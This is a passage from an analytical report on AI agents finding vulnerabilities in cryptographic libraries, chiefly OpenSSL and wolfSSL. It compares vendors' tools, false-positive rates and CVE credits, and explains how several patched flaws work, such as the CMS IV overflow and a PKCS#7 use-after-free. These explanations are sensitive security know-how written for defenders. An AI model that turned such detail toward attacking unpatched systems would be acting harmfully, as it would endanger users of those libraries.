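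The analyser uses different models for scanning, analysis and triage. Some are Anthropic's, but AISLE has not said which model found which flaw. Agarwal noted in April 2026 that the company had published neither its system's architecture nor its false-positive rate. An AI-written summary of a conference talk, Krivka and Vlcek (2026), *AI Found 12 Zero-Days In OpenSSL*, gives a false-positive rate below 5%, but this is weak evidence for such an important number. Cohere, an AI company, acquired AISLE in November 2026.

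Anthropic names its model and describes its method, so outsiders could copy much of the set-up. It pays professional security contractors to check reports. An outside firm, Calif, triaged the ECCSI flaw and reported it to wolfSSL. Anthropic's record dates the discovery to 29 March 2026, the report to 5 April and the publication to 20 May.

Anthropic keeps the details of unpatched flaws secret, and in April 2026 these flaws made up over 99% of those it had found. It publishes hashes of many of its reports, each a short fingerprint computed from the finished text. When a report comes out, anyone can check that it matches its hash. A match proves that Anthropic had written the report by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw is real.

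**wolfSSL** has built two AI tools, Fenrir and Skoll. wolfSSL's *Fenrir* describes a scanner that analyzes what the company's code is meant to do and how data moves through it. The company finds it most useful for detecting timing leaks and errors in handshake message order, ASN.1 parsing and certificate checks. Fenrir sends its findings to engineers and does not change the code. wolfSSL does not say which model Fenrir uses or give its error rate, and describes Skoll only as an AI-powered static analysis tool.

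OpenAI's agent Codex Security, first called Aardvark, starts by building a threat model. This model describes what the software does, which parts it trusts and where an attacker could reach it. The agent uses the model to look for flaws and rank them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, it then tries to trigger each suspected flaw in a sandbox and attaches a patch for a person to review.

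OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* lists GnuTLS, libssh and OpenSSH (a program for secure remote logins) among the projects that received reports of critical vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's list includes OpenSSL, probably through confusion with OpenSSH, so its article is poor evidence that Codex Security found anything in OpenSSL.

**Google** has reported fewer results from agents in this area. It made its 2024 OpenSSL discovery with a fuzz target. Agarwal describes Google's Big Sleep as a single agent, with no other agents trying to refute its findings, and his example is a flaw in the database engine SQLite. Google's other agent, CodeMender, matters to cryptographic libraries mainly for its patches.

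### Does it take the strongest model?

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview suggested that a new model had transformed the search for flaws. AISLE responded almost immediately with Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, which argued that the system around a model matters more than the model itself. It reported that small, cheap models could recover much of the analysis behind Anthropic's best-known finds. In one test, all eight models, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, spotted a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system.

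The set-up made the task much easier than the original search. Fort gave each model the vulnerable function and told it that the function handled network data and that an attacker's packet supplied a particular length. Some prompts also contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider numbers that wrap around when they get too large. Each model had to answer in one reply, without tools. None of the test cases came from a cryptographic library.

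A reader's comment on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to looking for a needle next to a single straw instead of in a haystack. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* made the same objection at greater length. Fort had already listed this limitation and called the results an upper bound on what the models could do alone. He replied that a good system narrows the search to suspicious functions, so a cheap model would often see code much like that in the test.

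Another critic, Chase Brower, tried one of the small models on the patched FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then ran several models three times each on the patched and unpatched versions.

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the patched code as safe | Harder OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Explained it fully |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Called the code robust |
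| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Missed it |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Explained part of it |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Saw the crash but dismissed its cause |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Missed it |

These six models raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 runs on safe code. That undermines the main result, since a model that calls nearly everything vulnerable will "find" every flaw. At this rate, scanning a library of 10,000 functions, ten of them vulnerable, would produce about 6,660 false alarms along with the ten real flaws. The false alarms are further evidence, as Fort argues, that the system around the model matters. But that system then has to separate the real flaws from the false alarms, which is the difficult part, and the test doesn't show that a cheap model could do it.

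AISLE's record on real libraries is better evidence for its view. It reported five of the seven flaws in OpenSSL's April 2026 release, while Anthropic reported one, and AISLE concluded that several models in a well-designed system beat one powerful model. The comparison doesn't account for how long or how hard each company had searched, and AISLE had been working on OpenSSL for eight months. Its system also used some strong models. In a later exchange, Fort distinguished the "toy experiments with tiny models" from AISLE's real searches.

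wolfSSL's experience points the other way. The company was already spending thousands of dollars a month on tests with Claude Opus and other models when Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on its code. The search led to eight CVEs, and wolfSSL wrote that none of the other models had found what Mythos did. This is valuable because it comes from a maintainer that doesn't sell the model. But Anthropic's researchers also brought their own method, so the model was not the only thing that changed.

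Carlini and colleagues held more of the set-up constant. They gave each model one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the severity of the worst crash it caused. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused around 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds. Mythos Preview caused 595 of these and also took full control of ten programs, while the other two models took full control of none. The benchmark is Anthropic's own and measures only memory errors, but the gap is hard to explain unless the choice of model has a large effect.

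The security firm Vidoc tried to reproduce the OpenBSD flaw with two strong models. Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 failed every time, The Decoder reported in *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. This supports Fort's narrower point that no one model is best at everything.

The two wolfSSL flaws from Berkeley are probably the clearest evidence that the system around the model matters. Mythos Preview had wolfSSL's source code, but Villa and colleagues could compare the library with twelve others. An agent finds more flaws by reading code when its model is better, and better checks catch some of those it still misses. AISLE is right that results don't depend only on the model, but its test with small models is weak evidence that the strongest models add little.

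### How often are the agents wrong?

Controlled tests on cryptography are scarce, and the clearest one had discouraging results. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, tested whether agents could separate real alerts from false ones in the output of traditional static analysers. Their best setup, which used Claude Sonnet 4, completed 1,411 of 1,415 test programs with known vulnerabilities and wrongly dismissed 314 of those it completed (22%).

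The overall figure combines very different results for different types of flaw. The agent missed about 1% of database injection flaws, where an attacker's text becomes part of a command, but 77% of weak encryption flaws and 85% of weak hashing flaws. Xiong and Zhang suggest that it treated many of the encryption and hashing alerts as advice about good practice, or relied on protections that didn't exist.

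Sonnet 4 dates from 2025 and is weak by current standards. The test programs were also small web applications that used an outdated algorithm, a very different problem from a subtle error inside OpenSSL. Even so, the result is a reason not to let an agent discard cryptographic findings without a check. As in the padding-oracle case, the agent judged security by what usually holds for similar code.

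Agarwal reports results from real searches of seven projects. Agents proposed about 171 possible security flaws, and reviewing agents rejected about 79% of them. For wolfSSL and an image-colour library combined, they rejected 25 of 30. In each of two review rounds, some agents argued that a flaw was real while others tried to refute it. The refuting agents saw only the claim in the first round, but in the second some also saw a summary of the analysis so far. A model from a different company then gave a second opinion.

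Reviewers can also be wrong, so the rejection rate only approximates the false-positive rate. They unanimously rejected a flaw in the colour library because it needed a 174-megabyte file to trigger. Agarwal overrode them and assigned another agent to look for a smaller file. It found one of 4.8 kilobytes, and the flaw received a CVE. Copies of one model also tend to make the same errors, so agreement between them is weak evidence. In wolfSSL, three agents misread the byte order in a standard in the same way, and a stronger model that started afresh noticed the mistake.

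Agarwal's first search of OpenSSL produced no CVE. His second, with compulsory tests and more focused instructions, led to a CVE of Moderate severity. He cautions that he had also learned a great deal between the searches and chose different targets, so the new procedure may not fully explain the better result. He also says that none of his agents found a vulnerability autonomously. Carlini and colleagues, who had a stronger model and a much larger budget, say that almost all of their vulnerability discoveries involved no human help after the first prompt.

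Newer models still raised false alarms in the spring of 2026. The security company Palo Alto Networks saw a false-positive rate of about 30% across its products with Mythos and two other strong models, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The rate fell once the company gave the model more information about the software. Mythos also found one minor vulnerability in curl, along with several false positives.

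These rates don't contradict Anthropic's perfect record on 112 Firefox bugs, because a sanitizer had confirmed each of those bugs before Mozilla saw it. Checking a claim that a library accepts the wrong certificate instead requires a second library, a well-designed test or a person who knows the standard.

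## How many flaws has AI found, and in which libraries?

Maintainers' advisories are a better basis for a count than finders' announcements, because a maintainer lists a flaw only after accepting that it is real. OpenSSL published at least 85 vulnerabilities between January 2024 and mid-November 2026. AI found, or took a substantial part in finding, 26 of them, and it probably found seven more that an Anthropic engineer reported. Most of these flaws are minor. AI has also found at least ten flaws in wolfSSL.

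### OpenSSL's record

OpenSSL has published at least 70 flaws so far in 2026. Its page for version 3.5 lists 65 that affected that version. *Vulnerabilities*, its page for all versions, lists four more, and the advisory of 9 June, OpenSSL (2026), lists another that affects only version 4.0. Other flaws specific to the newest versions could raise the total slightly.

OpenSSL published nine flaws in 2024 and six in 2025. Blessing and colleagues counted 153 from 2010 to 2020, or about 14 a year. The total for 2026 is already about five times that average.

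It is harder to tell which of the 85 were found by AI. Only two entries credit an AI system by name: Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen in October 2024 and Claude in June 2026. One names no finder, and the rest credit people and companies.

Statements by the finders supply some of the missing information. AISLE says its system finds the flaws, so those credited to AISLE count as AI-found. CVE-2026-34183, a Moderate flaw credited to Abhinav Agarwal, also counts because it matches the result of his second search with AI agents. Alex Gaynor's credits include an employer, Anthropic, but no tool, so the table lists them as probable.

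| Published | Flaws | High / Moderate / Low | AI-found | Most frequent finders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (nine dates) | 9 | 0 / 1 / 8 | 1 | Google's OSS-Fuzz (2) |
| January to May 2025 | 3 | 1 / 0 / 2 | 0 | Red Hat (2) |
| 30 September 2025 | 3 | 0 / 2 / 1 | 3 | AISLE (3) |
| 27 January 2026 | 12 | 1 / 1 / 10 | 12 | AISLE (12) |
| 13 March 2026 | 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 | Viktor Dukhovni of OpenSSL (1) |
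| 7 April 2026 | 7 | 0 / 1 / 6 | 5 | AISLE (5) |
| 9 June 2026 | 18 | 1 / 5 / 12 | 4, plus 7 probable | Alex Gaynor (7), Bhabani Sankar Das (3) |
| 5 and 13 August 2026 | 2 | 0 / 0 / 2 | 0 | Das (1), Trail of Bits (1) |
| 25 August 2026 | 9 | 0 / 3 / 6 | 0 | Trail of Bits (4), Das (2) |
| 29 September 2026 | 13 | 1 / 0 / 12 | 1 | Das (4), Trail of Bits (2) |
| 10 and 17 November 2026 | 8 | 0 / 0 / 8 | 0 | Trail of Bits (2), Rochester Institute of Technology (2) |

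The number of flaws found by AI is two if the official credit must name an AI system, and 26 if it is enough for the finder to say they used AI. Six of those 26 also had other finders, so 20 were reported only by people who said they used AI. Adding Gaynor's seven to the 26 gives 33.

None of the 85 flaws was rated Critical, and four were rated High. AISLE found one of these, a buffer overflow in the CMS code. Thai Duong of the security firm Calif found another with Claude, a use of freed memory during signature checks. Apple and the independent researcher Laurent Gaffie reported the other two, with no mention of AI. Of the 33 flaws that AI found or probably found, nine were Moderate or High, compared with eight of the other 52. The flaws AI found were somewhat more serious on average, though the numbers are small.

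Only three of the 70 flaws from 2026 were in a FIPS module, the certified part of the library. AISLE or Anthropic is credited on two of them.

### AISLE's three claims

AISLE's claim that it found three of OpenSSL's four CVEs in 2025 is correct if the count includes only flaws that were published that year and have CVE numbers beginning with 2025. OpenSSL also published two flaws with 2024 numbers in January and February 2025, so AISLE found three of the six flaws published that year.

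Counting flaws by the year in their CVE numbers instead of by publication date doesn't always favour AISLE. Ten of the flaws that OpenSSL published in January 2026 have 2025 numbers, and AISLE found all ten, which brings its share of OpenSSL's 2025-numbered flaws to 13 of 14.

Every entry in OpenSSL's January 2026 advisory credits AISLE's staff, so the claim of twelve out of twelve is correct. AISLE shares the credit for one flaw, CVE-2025-11187, which it reported on 11 September 2025 and which Hamza, a researcher from Metadust, reported independently on 14 October (OpenSSL, 2026). Three of the twelve flaws are the same mistake in different places, where code used an ASN.1 value without first checking its type.

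AISLE says it found five of the seven OpenSSL flaws announced in April 2026. This matches the advisory of 7 April, but the accompanying release fixed eight flaws, according to Help Net Security's *OpenSSL 3.6.2 lands with eight CVE fixes* (2026). OpenSSL had announced the eighth in March, before the fix was ready to ship, and Dukhovni had found it himself.

Shared credit matters more in April than in January. AISLE shares credit for three of the five flaws credited to it in the April advisory. It shares two with several outside researchers, including a team from Tencent, and one of those entries names eight people. It shares the third with Gaynor, and that flaw is the only one in the advisory credited to Anthropic. This makes "five against one" an even poorer comparison of the two companies' methods.

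All three claims cover short periods in which AISLE did well. OpenSSL published 73 flaws between September 2025, when AISLE's first OpenSSL discoveries came out, and November 2026. It credited AISLE with finding 23 of them, or 32%. AISLE found all 15 flaws in the first two batches of that period, but only two of 18 in June and one of 32 from August onwards. It may have searched less, or already found the flaws its system can detect. Other finders may also have started to find flaws before AISLE does.

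### Seven reports in two days

The June advisory is the largest of the period, and eight of its 18 entries credit Gaynor or Claude. The entry that credits Claude is for the High-rated flaw from Calif, which Duong reported on 27 April "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research".

Gaynor reported five of the other seven flaws to OpenSSL on 16 April and two the next day. The timing suggests an automated search, and Anthropic was using Mythos Preview to search open-source software that spring. However, an experienced auditor could also collect findings for months and send them together. Gaynor is an Anthropic engineer and probably used Claude, but without a statement about the tool, these seven flaws don't meet the strict definition of AI-found.

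Someone else reported three of the flaws before Anthropic or AISLE did. Gaynor reported two of them, one more than six weeks after Pavol Žáčik of Red Hat and the other five weeks after Asim Viladi Oglu Manizada. AISLE reported the third, a flaw in certificate-status checks, nine days after a researcher at the University of Illinois. OpenSSL would presumably have fixed all three without Anthropic or AISLE. No one else reported the other eight of June's 11 flaws that AI found or probably found.

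The dates in the advisory also show how far publication lags behind discovery. OpenSSL first learned of 15 of the 18 flaws in March or April, and of one in January. Later batches had similar delays. Agarwal reported a timing leak on 2 May, and OpenSSL published it on 29 September, almost five months later. The flaws that AI agents found in the autumn of 2026 may therefore not be published until 2027.

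### Who found the rest?

The credits changed abruptly after June. AI found, or probably found, 28 of the 38 flaws that OpenSSL published from January to June. Of the 32 it published from August to mid-November, only one has a finder who declares using AI. That flaw has three finders, including one from AISLE.

New flaws kept appearing at least as fast as before, and two finders account for half of them. Bhabani Sankar Das, whom OpenSSL credits without naming an employer, is credited with eight, and the security consultancy Trail of Bits with nine, including one credited to both. Over the whole year, at least one of four finders is credited on 45 of the 70 flaws.

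| Finder | Flaws in 2026 | Found alone | Does the finder or credit declare AI use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE | 20 | 14 | Yes, the company says its system finds the flaws |
| Bhabani Sankar Das | 11 | 3 | Not in the credits |
| Trail of Bits | 9 | 5 | Not in the credits |
| Alex Gaynor (Anthropic) | 8 | 5 | Not in the credits |

At least one of the finders who did not say whether they used AI probably did. Trail of Bits develops AI tools for finding bugs, but it also employs cryptographers who could have found these flaws by reading the code. Das reported three flaws in message-handling code on 15 and 16 May. An AI agent could have found them in quick succession, but a person could also have worked through a neglected part of the library and reported the results together.

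Researchers' employers are little help in telling whether AI found a flaw. Palo Alto Networks tested its own products with Mythos that spring, and one of its researchers shares a June credit for an OpenSSL flaw, but the entry doesn't link the flaw to that testing. Another credit goes to a researcher at "AntAISecurityLab", a name that suggests an interest in AI but doesn't show how the flaw was found. It is also unclear whether Agarwal used AI to find his timing leak. He had searched OpenSSL with agents earlier in the year and may well have done so again, but the credit mentions only him and another researcher, Feng Xue.

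Some people also have more reason than others to declare that they used AI. A company that sells an AI analyser wants to publicise what it finds, while a consultant or student gains less from disclosing AI use and may worry that maintainers will take the report less seriously. A list of declared AI finds will therefore tend to consist of finds by companies with an AI product, and will understate how much everyone else uses the same models.

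For 2026, the AI-found total is at least 22, probably at least 29, and possibly well over half of the 70. The number of flaws declared as AI-found fell to one after June. This is weak evidence that AI found fewer flaws, since it could equally mean that AI tools had spread to people who don't disclose using them.

### wolfSSL and other libraries

wolfSSL's maintainers attribute eight CVEs to Anthropic's search with Mythos Preview. Villa and colleagues' agents found two more, which makes ten.

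The true number is probably higher, because wolfSSL also searches its code with its own tools, Fenrir and Skoll. If a company's tool finds a flaw first, the company can fix it without an outside credit, and sometimes without a CVE. This would make wolfSSL's record look better or worse than OpenSSL's regardless of the quality of the code.

For GnuTLS, the main evidence of AI involvement is OpenAI's list of projects that received reports of critical vulnerabilities from its agent. A vendor's list can show that AI took part, but not how serious the maintainers considered the flaws. "Critical" may also have a different meaning in a product announcement than in an advisory.

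OpenSSL is better known than wolfSSL and has attracted far more finders, so the gap between their totals, 33 flaws and ten, does not show which library is safer. The totals for Botan, NSS, Mbed TLS, BoringSSL, AWS-LC and Go's cryptography packages call for the same caution. A library with few flaws credited to AI may have good code, but it may also have few searchers or advisories that say little about how flaws were found. BoringSSL's single CVE from 2010 to 2020 was similarly misleading.

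### What a CVE count leaves out

The number of CVEs is only a rough measure of the number of flaws. CVE-2026-34182 covers two weaknesses in how OpenSSL handles one type of encrypted message: it accepts an unsuitable cipher and an authentication tag that is far too short. But two of the April entries describe nearly the same missing check in neighbouring parts of the CMS code. Someone who reports many small variations of one mistake can therefore get more CVEs than someone who reports a single deep problem.

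Maintainers also have to decide whether a bug is a vulnerability, and in two OpenSSL cases that decision depended on a guess about what other people's programs do. OpenSSL issued no CVE for the endless loop that Caswell fixed in 2023, because no sensible program seemed likely to supply the bad polynomial that triggered it. In November 2026, it issued a CVE for an encryption function that runs forever if the recipient's certificate describes an absurd elliptic curve, because an attacker might supply such a certificate.

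The same coding error can count as a vulnerability in one protocol but not in another. In September 2026, OpenSSL fixed its handling of encrypted records that are too short to be valid. In DTLS, an attacker could use one such record to end someone else's connection, so the error received a CVE. In TLS, any record that fails to decrypt ends the connection anyway, and OpenSSL treated the error there as only a departure from the standard.

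Other fixes are left out of the count because they have no CVE. When OpenSSL fixed a crash in its PKCS#12 code in January 2024, it also fixed a similar problem in a function that writes signed messages. OpenSSL did not consider the second problem significant for security, so it has no CVE of its own. A flaw called HollowByte reportedly also received a fix but no CVE.

The rise in OpenSSL CVEs is unlikely to be mostly the result of OpenSSL issuing them more readily as reports increased. If it were, we would expect the extra flaws to be overwhelmingly rated Low, but Low flaws made up 89% of the total in 2024 and 81% in 2026. OpenSSL may still be giving CVEs to some Low flaws that it would once have fixed without one, which would make 2026 look worse than it was. The ratings can't rule this out.

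### More flaws or more searching?

OpenSSL lists the versions each flaw affects, which makes it possible to separate old mistakes from new ones. Version 3.0.0 came out in September 2021, so anyone who searched the library in 2024 could in principle have found a flaw already present in that version.

| Year of publication | Flaws already in version 3.0.0 | Flaws introduced later |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9 | 0 |
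| 2025 | 2 | 4 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 37 | 33 |

Four times as many old flaws were found in 2026 as in 2024. Because these flaws already existed, the increase must come mainly from more or better searching, and perhaps partly from a lower threshold for assigning CVEs. Of the 37 flaws, 25 were also in version 1.1.1, from 2018, and 17 of those were in version 1.0.2, from 2015.

AI accounts for much of this increase. It found, or probably found, 17 of the 37 old flaws. But the other 20 are far more than the eight that people and ordinary fuzzing found in 2024. Undeclared use of AI may explain some of them, and so may an increase in the number of people looking. OpenSSL credited eight finders in 2024 and more than 60 people and teams in 2026, including staff at Amazon, Nvidia, Red Hat and Tencent. Some of these people may have started looking because AI companies had shown that there were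 many flaws to find.

New features have also brought new flaws to OpenSSL. Of the 33 flaws introduced after version 3.0.0, 14 concern QUIC, which OpenSSL has supported since version 3.2 and, for servers, since version 3.5. Several of these 14 let a remote client use up a server's memory, a typical weakness of new protocol code. The finders of only two of the 14 declared that they used AI.

Even the QUIC flaws were found partly because of more searching. OpenSSL released its first QUIC code in 2023 but published no QUIC vulnerabilities in 2024 or 2025. It then published 11 of the 14 between August and November 2026.

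Old flaws made up a smaller share of the later finds. Of the 38 flaws that OpenSSL published up to June 2026, 24 were already in version 3.0.0, compared with 13 of the 32 published since August. There may be fewer old flaws left that current methods can find, or the searchers may have moved on to QUIC. A few months of advisories is not enough to tell.

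## Which memory, parsing and resource errors does AI find?

Of the 26 OpenSSL flaws that AI found, 21 are memory errors. Another two let an attacker use up a computer's memory, and the other three are logic errors or timing leaks. Most of the 26 are in code that reads messages, key files and certificates, and only four are in the cryptographic primitives or the arithmetic they use.

Official weakness labels are incomplete. OpenSSL has printed CWE labels on its vulnerability page only since August 2026, and just one of the 26 flaws is that recent. Other records fill some gaps. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-15467* (2026) labels that flaw an out-of-bounds write, and OpenSSL's *CVE-2026-45447* labels another a use after free. The labels also tend to name the symptom rather than the cause. For example, when OpenSSL's certificate-management code read a value as the wrong type, the label was "NULL Pointer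 Dereference". The table therefore classifies each flaw by the cause its advisory describes.

| Cause | Primitives and arithmetic | Message and file formats | Certificate checks | TLS and QUIC | Utilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read or write out of bounds | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Memory used or freed after it was freed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Missing value assumed present | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
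| Value read as the wrong ASN.1 type | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Memory exhaustion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Logic error or timing leak | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 26 |

CMS and PKCS#12 each have four flaws in the "formats" column. Two more are in PKCS#7, the older format from which CMS developed, and one is in the code for signed timestamps. The table leaves out the seven flaws that Alex Gaynor of Anthropic probably found with AI, none of which is a memory error.

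### The FIPS boundary

Of the 26 flaws, 25 are outside OpenSSL's FIPS module. The exception is CVE-2026-28386, in the code for AES's CFB mode. According to OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, the code could read up to 15 bytes too far on processors with certain newer instructions. This happened only if one call left a block incomplete and the next call supplied too little data to finish it. The extra bytes never reached the output, so the worst result was a crash. AISLE reported the flaw on 6 January 2026, and Anthropic found it independently 63 days later.

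Adding Gaynor's seven flaws brings the total to 31 of 33 (94%). The second exception is CVE-2026-42770, a faulty check in a form of Diffie–Hellman key exchange.

This is weak evidence of how well the certified code is written, because the module contains approved algorithms but not the parsers, TLS or QUIC. As a result, 22 of the 26 flaws are in kinds of code that it doesn't include. The other four are in primitives and arithmetic, and two of those involve algorithms that are not approved. Of the 41 flaws found in 2026 without any sign of AI, also only one affects the module, CVE-2026-31790 from Simo Sorce of Red Hat. An organisation that uses the certified module still needs nearly all of the patches, because its programs read messages and certificates with the ordinary library.

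### A limit that limited nothing

AISLE found CVE-2025-15467, one of the two most serious AI-found flaws, in how OpenSSL reads the initialisation vector (IV) of an encrypted CMS message. The IV is a value that makes each encryption under the same key come out differently. The sender includes it in the message, and OpenSSL has to read it before decrypting the message or checking that it is authentic, so an attacker can reach this code without knowing any key.

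The function that reads the IV set aside a buffer of 16 bytes. It then called a helper function twice, once to learn the IV's length and once to copy it. Frichette (2026), in *OpenSSL January 2026 Security Update*, traced the mistake to a misunderstanding between the two functions. Suppose that the message contains an IV of 40 bytes:

1. The function calls the helper with a maximum of 16. The helper returns the IV's full length, 40.
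2. The function checks only that this number is greater than zero.
3. The function calls the helper again, now with 40 as the maximum. The helper copies 40 bytes into the 16-byte buffer, and 24 of them land in the memory beyond it.

The programmer had supplied the right limit, so someone reading only this function could easily assume the limit worked. The error is visible only in the helper, which returns the full length even when it exceeds the maximum.

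The buffer was on the stack, where a program keeps a function's local variables and the address of the code to run next. An attacker who overwrites that address may be able to take control of the program. To prevent this, compilers can place a random value, called a stack canary, after the buffer and add a check that stops the program if the value has changed. When Frichette tried a malformed message on OpenSSL 3.0.2, this check stopped the program, which is still a successful denial of service.

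OpenSSL rated the flaw High rather than Critical, a rating its policy reserves for flaws that affect common configurations and are likely to be exploitable. To be attacked through this flaw, a victim has to decrypt CMS messages from strangers, as an email security gateway might. A web server that uses OpenSSL only for TLS is unlikely to be exposed.

Ouzan (2026), in *Potentially Critical RCE Vulnerability in OpenSSL*, reported that the security company JFrog had gone beyond causing a crash and used the flaw to run its own code. She expected the US vulnerability database to rate it at least High and possibly Critical. But she didn't say which protections were on during the test, and she added that a real attacker would probably need a second flaw that leaks information to get past them. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-15467* rates the flaw Important and says the company builds OpenSSL with stack protection,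 which reduces the risk of code execution but not of a crash. Frichette warned that embedded systems and security appliances may lack such protection. High seems a fair rating, because an attacker can easily cause a crash but would find it hard to take over a mainstream system.

### Freeing an object that belonged to the caller

CVE-2026-45447, the other High-rated flaw, is in the PKCS#7 function that checks signed messages, such as signed emails. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-AYWQW7P2 · openssl/openssl* attributes the discovery to Claude and dates it to 28 March 2026.

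A program that calls this function can supply the message's content in an object of its own. The signed message includes a set of the hash algorithms that its signers used. For each algorithm, OpenSSL puts a filter in front of the program's object, so that the data passes through the filter and gets hashed as OpenSSL reads it. With one algorithm, the chain looks like this:

hash filter → program's object

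After the check, OpenSSL detached the first item in the chain and freed it. That was correct as long as the first item was a filter. If the set of algorithms was empty, OpenSSL added no filters, and the chain was only:

program's object

OpenSSL then freed an object that it didn't own. The program would normally free the same object a moment later, using memory that was no longer reserved for it. This would usually crash the program, but if something else had reused the memory in the meantime, an attacker might be able to run code.

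An empty set is valid ASN.1, so the parser accepted it. With the fix, OpenSSL frees the items one at a time and stops when it reaches the program's object.

The flaw affects OpenSSL versions back to 1.0.2, but programs that use the newer CMS functions for the same job are safe. OpenSSL rated it High because it might allow remote code execution "in some application contexts". Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45447* gives it a CVSS score of 8.1 out of 10 and describes the attack as highly complex. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-45447 (GCVE-0-2026-45447)* includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which found no known exploitation and no easy way to automate an attack, but said a successful attack would give total control. CISA recorded its assessment the day after the advisory came out, so the lack of known attacks was weak evidence of safety.

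Anthropic's record also shows why the maintainers' advisory is the better source. The page lists the maintainers' severity as "critical", but OpenSSL rated the flaw High, and the data file on the same page also lists it as High. OpenSSL received the report on 27 April, according to its advisory, but Anthropic's timeline lists the report as sent to the maintainers on 28 May.

Neither document reports a working takeover, unlike JFrog's article on the CMS flaw. But Anthropic's record includes a crash trace from a sanitizer, which is good evidence that the memory error is real.

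OpenSSL had already rated both flaws when it adjusted its severity definitions on 17 June 2026, a change Mráz recorded. The maintainers may therefore have used wording that differs from the current definitions.

### Small mistakes in many places

Most of the other flaws can only crash a program, and many are the same few mistakes repeated in different files.

One common error is assuming that a field is present. Certificate authorities publish lists of certificates they have revoked, and a "delta" list contains only the changes since the last full list. Each delta list should include an identifying number. In CVE-2026-28388, which AISLE found, OpenSSL read this number without checking that it was there. If it was missing, the code followed a NULL pointer and the program crashed. An attack works only if the program has delta lists enabled and processes a malformed one from the attacker, so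 OpenSSL rated the flaw Low.

The same advisory covers two cases of this mistake in the CMS code, where the standard makes certain algorithm parameters optional. Another case, CVE-2026-42766, came out in June. Five people found it, and none has declared using AI.

Another mistake is to read a value as the wrong type. OpenSSL has a general-purpose container for ASN.1 values, which can hold a number, text, a sequence of other values and so on. A tag records the type. AISLE's CVE-2025-69420 is in the code that handles signed timestamps, which prove that a document existed at a certain time. The code expected a sequence and used the contents as one without checking the tag. If an attacker supplied a different type, the program treated unrelated bytes as the address of a sequence and usually crashed.

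The attacker's control varies by case. In a similar PKCS#12 flaw, CVE-2026-22795, the false address could only be between 0 and 255. Modern operating systems deliberately leave that region empty, so the attacker can reliably crash the program but do nothing more.

OpenSSL rated all three of AISLE's wrong-type flaws Low. In August 2026 it published another wrong-type flaw, CVE-2026-63076, which it rated Moderate. Ying Dong and Bhabani Sankar Das, who found it, have not declared using AI. The coding mistake was similar, but it was in server code for managing certificates, where an attacker could trigger it over the network without a password.

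A third kind of mistake is to reserve memory before checking a limit. TLS 1.3 lets a computer send a compressed certificate along with its uncompressed size. OpenSSL limits certificate size, but in CVE-2025-66199 it reserved a buffer of the stated size without applying that limit. AISLE found that an attacker could make it reserve about 22 MiB per connection, so a thousand simultaneous connections would take up more than 20 GiB. Heartbleed also came from trusting a stated length, but it leaked private memory, which this bug doesn't do. Visitors can't exploit the bug on an ordinary web server, because the server doesn't ask them for certificates.

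### How QUIC connections fill up memory

QUIC gives an attacker many chances to exhaust memory because each side must store a lot of information about the other. One side may send a "path challenge" to test whether a network route works, and the other must answer it. OpenSSL kept a copy of each answer until the other side confirmed receiving it. In CVE-2026-34183, an attacker could send challenges endlessly and never confirm receiving the answers, so the copies accumulated until the program ran out of memory. OSV's *CVE-2026-34183* lists the weakness as CWE-1325, the label for repeated allocations without an overall limit.

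Agarwal found this flaw using AI agents. Most of the similar flaws were found by people who have not declared using AI, so they illustrate the type of error but can't be counted as AI discoveries.

| Flaw | What the attacker does | Effect on memory | AI use declared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-34183 | Sends challenges and never confirms the answers | Grows without limit | Yes, by Agarwal but not in the credit |
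| CVE-2026-75804 | Sends more data than the limit for the whole connection | About 100 MB instead of 768 KiB | No |
| CVE-2026-84784 | Keeps replacing connection identifiers and withholds confirmations | About 400 MB | No |
| CVE-2026-124709 | Opens streams and cancels them early | About 300 bytes per stream, without limit | No |

The flaw involving canceled streams lets memory use grow without limit, but OpenSSL rated it Low, whereas it rated the flood of path challenges Moderate. Each canceled stream takes up 300 bytes, so an attacker would have to open and cancel more than three million to use up one gigabyte, and OpenSSL limits how fast they accumulate.

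### Why fuzzing had missed them

*AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero days* dates three of the January flaws to between 1998 and 2000, and Fort's article traces one of them to SSLeay, OpenSSL's predecessor. Fuzzers missed these flaws for years, for several reasons.

Many flaws depend on options that few programs use. The revocation-list flaw requires delta lists to be switched on. CVE-2026-42765, another AISLE discovery, requires two certificate-checking options that are both off by default and a particular kind of certificate chain. As with the Suite B flaw, a fuzzer reaches such code only if its target turns the options on. Hardware can also keep a fuzzer from reaching a flaw, as an older processor would never run the faulty AES-CFB code.

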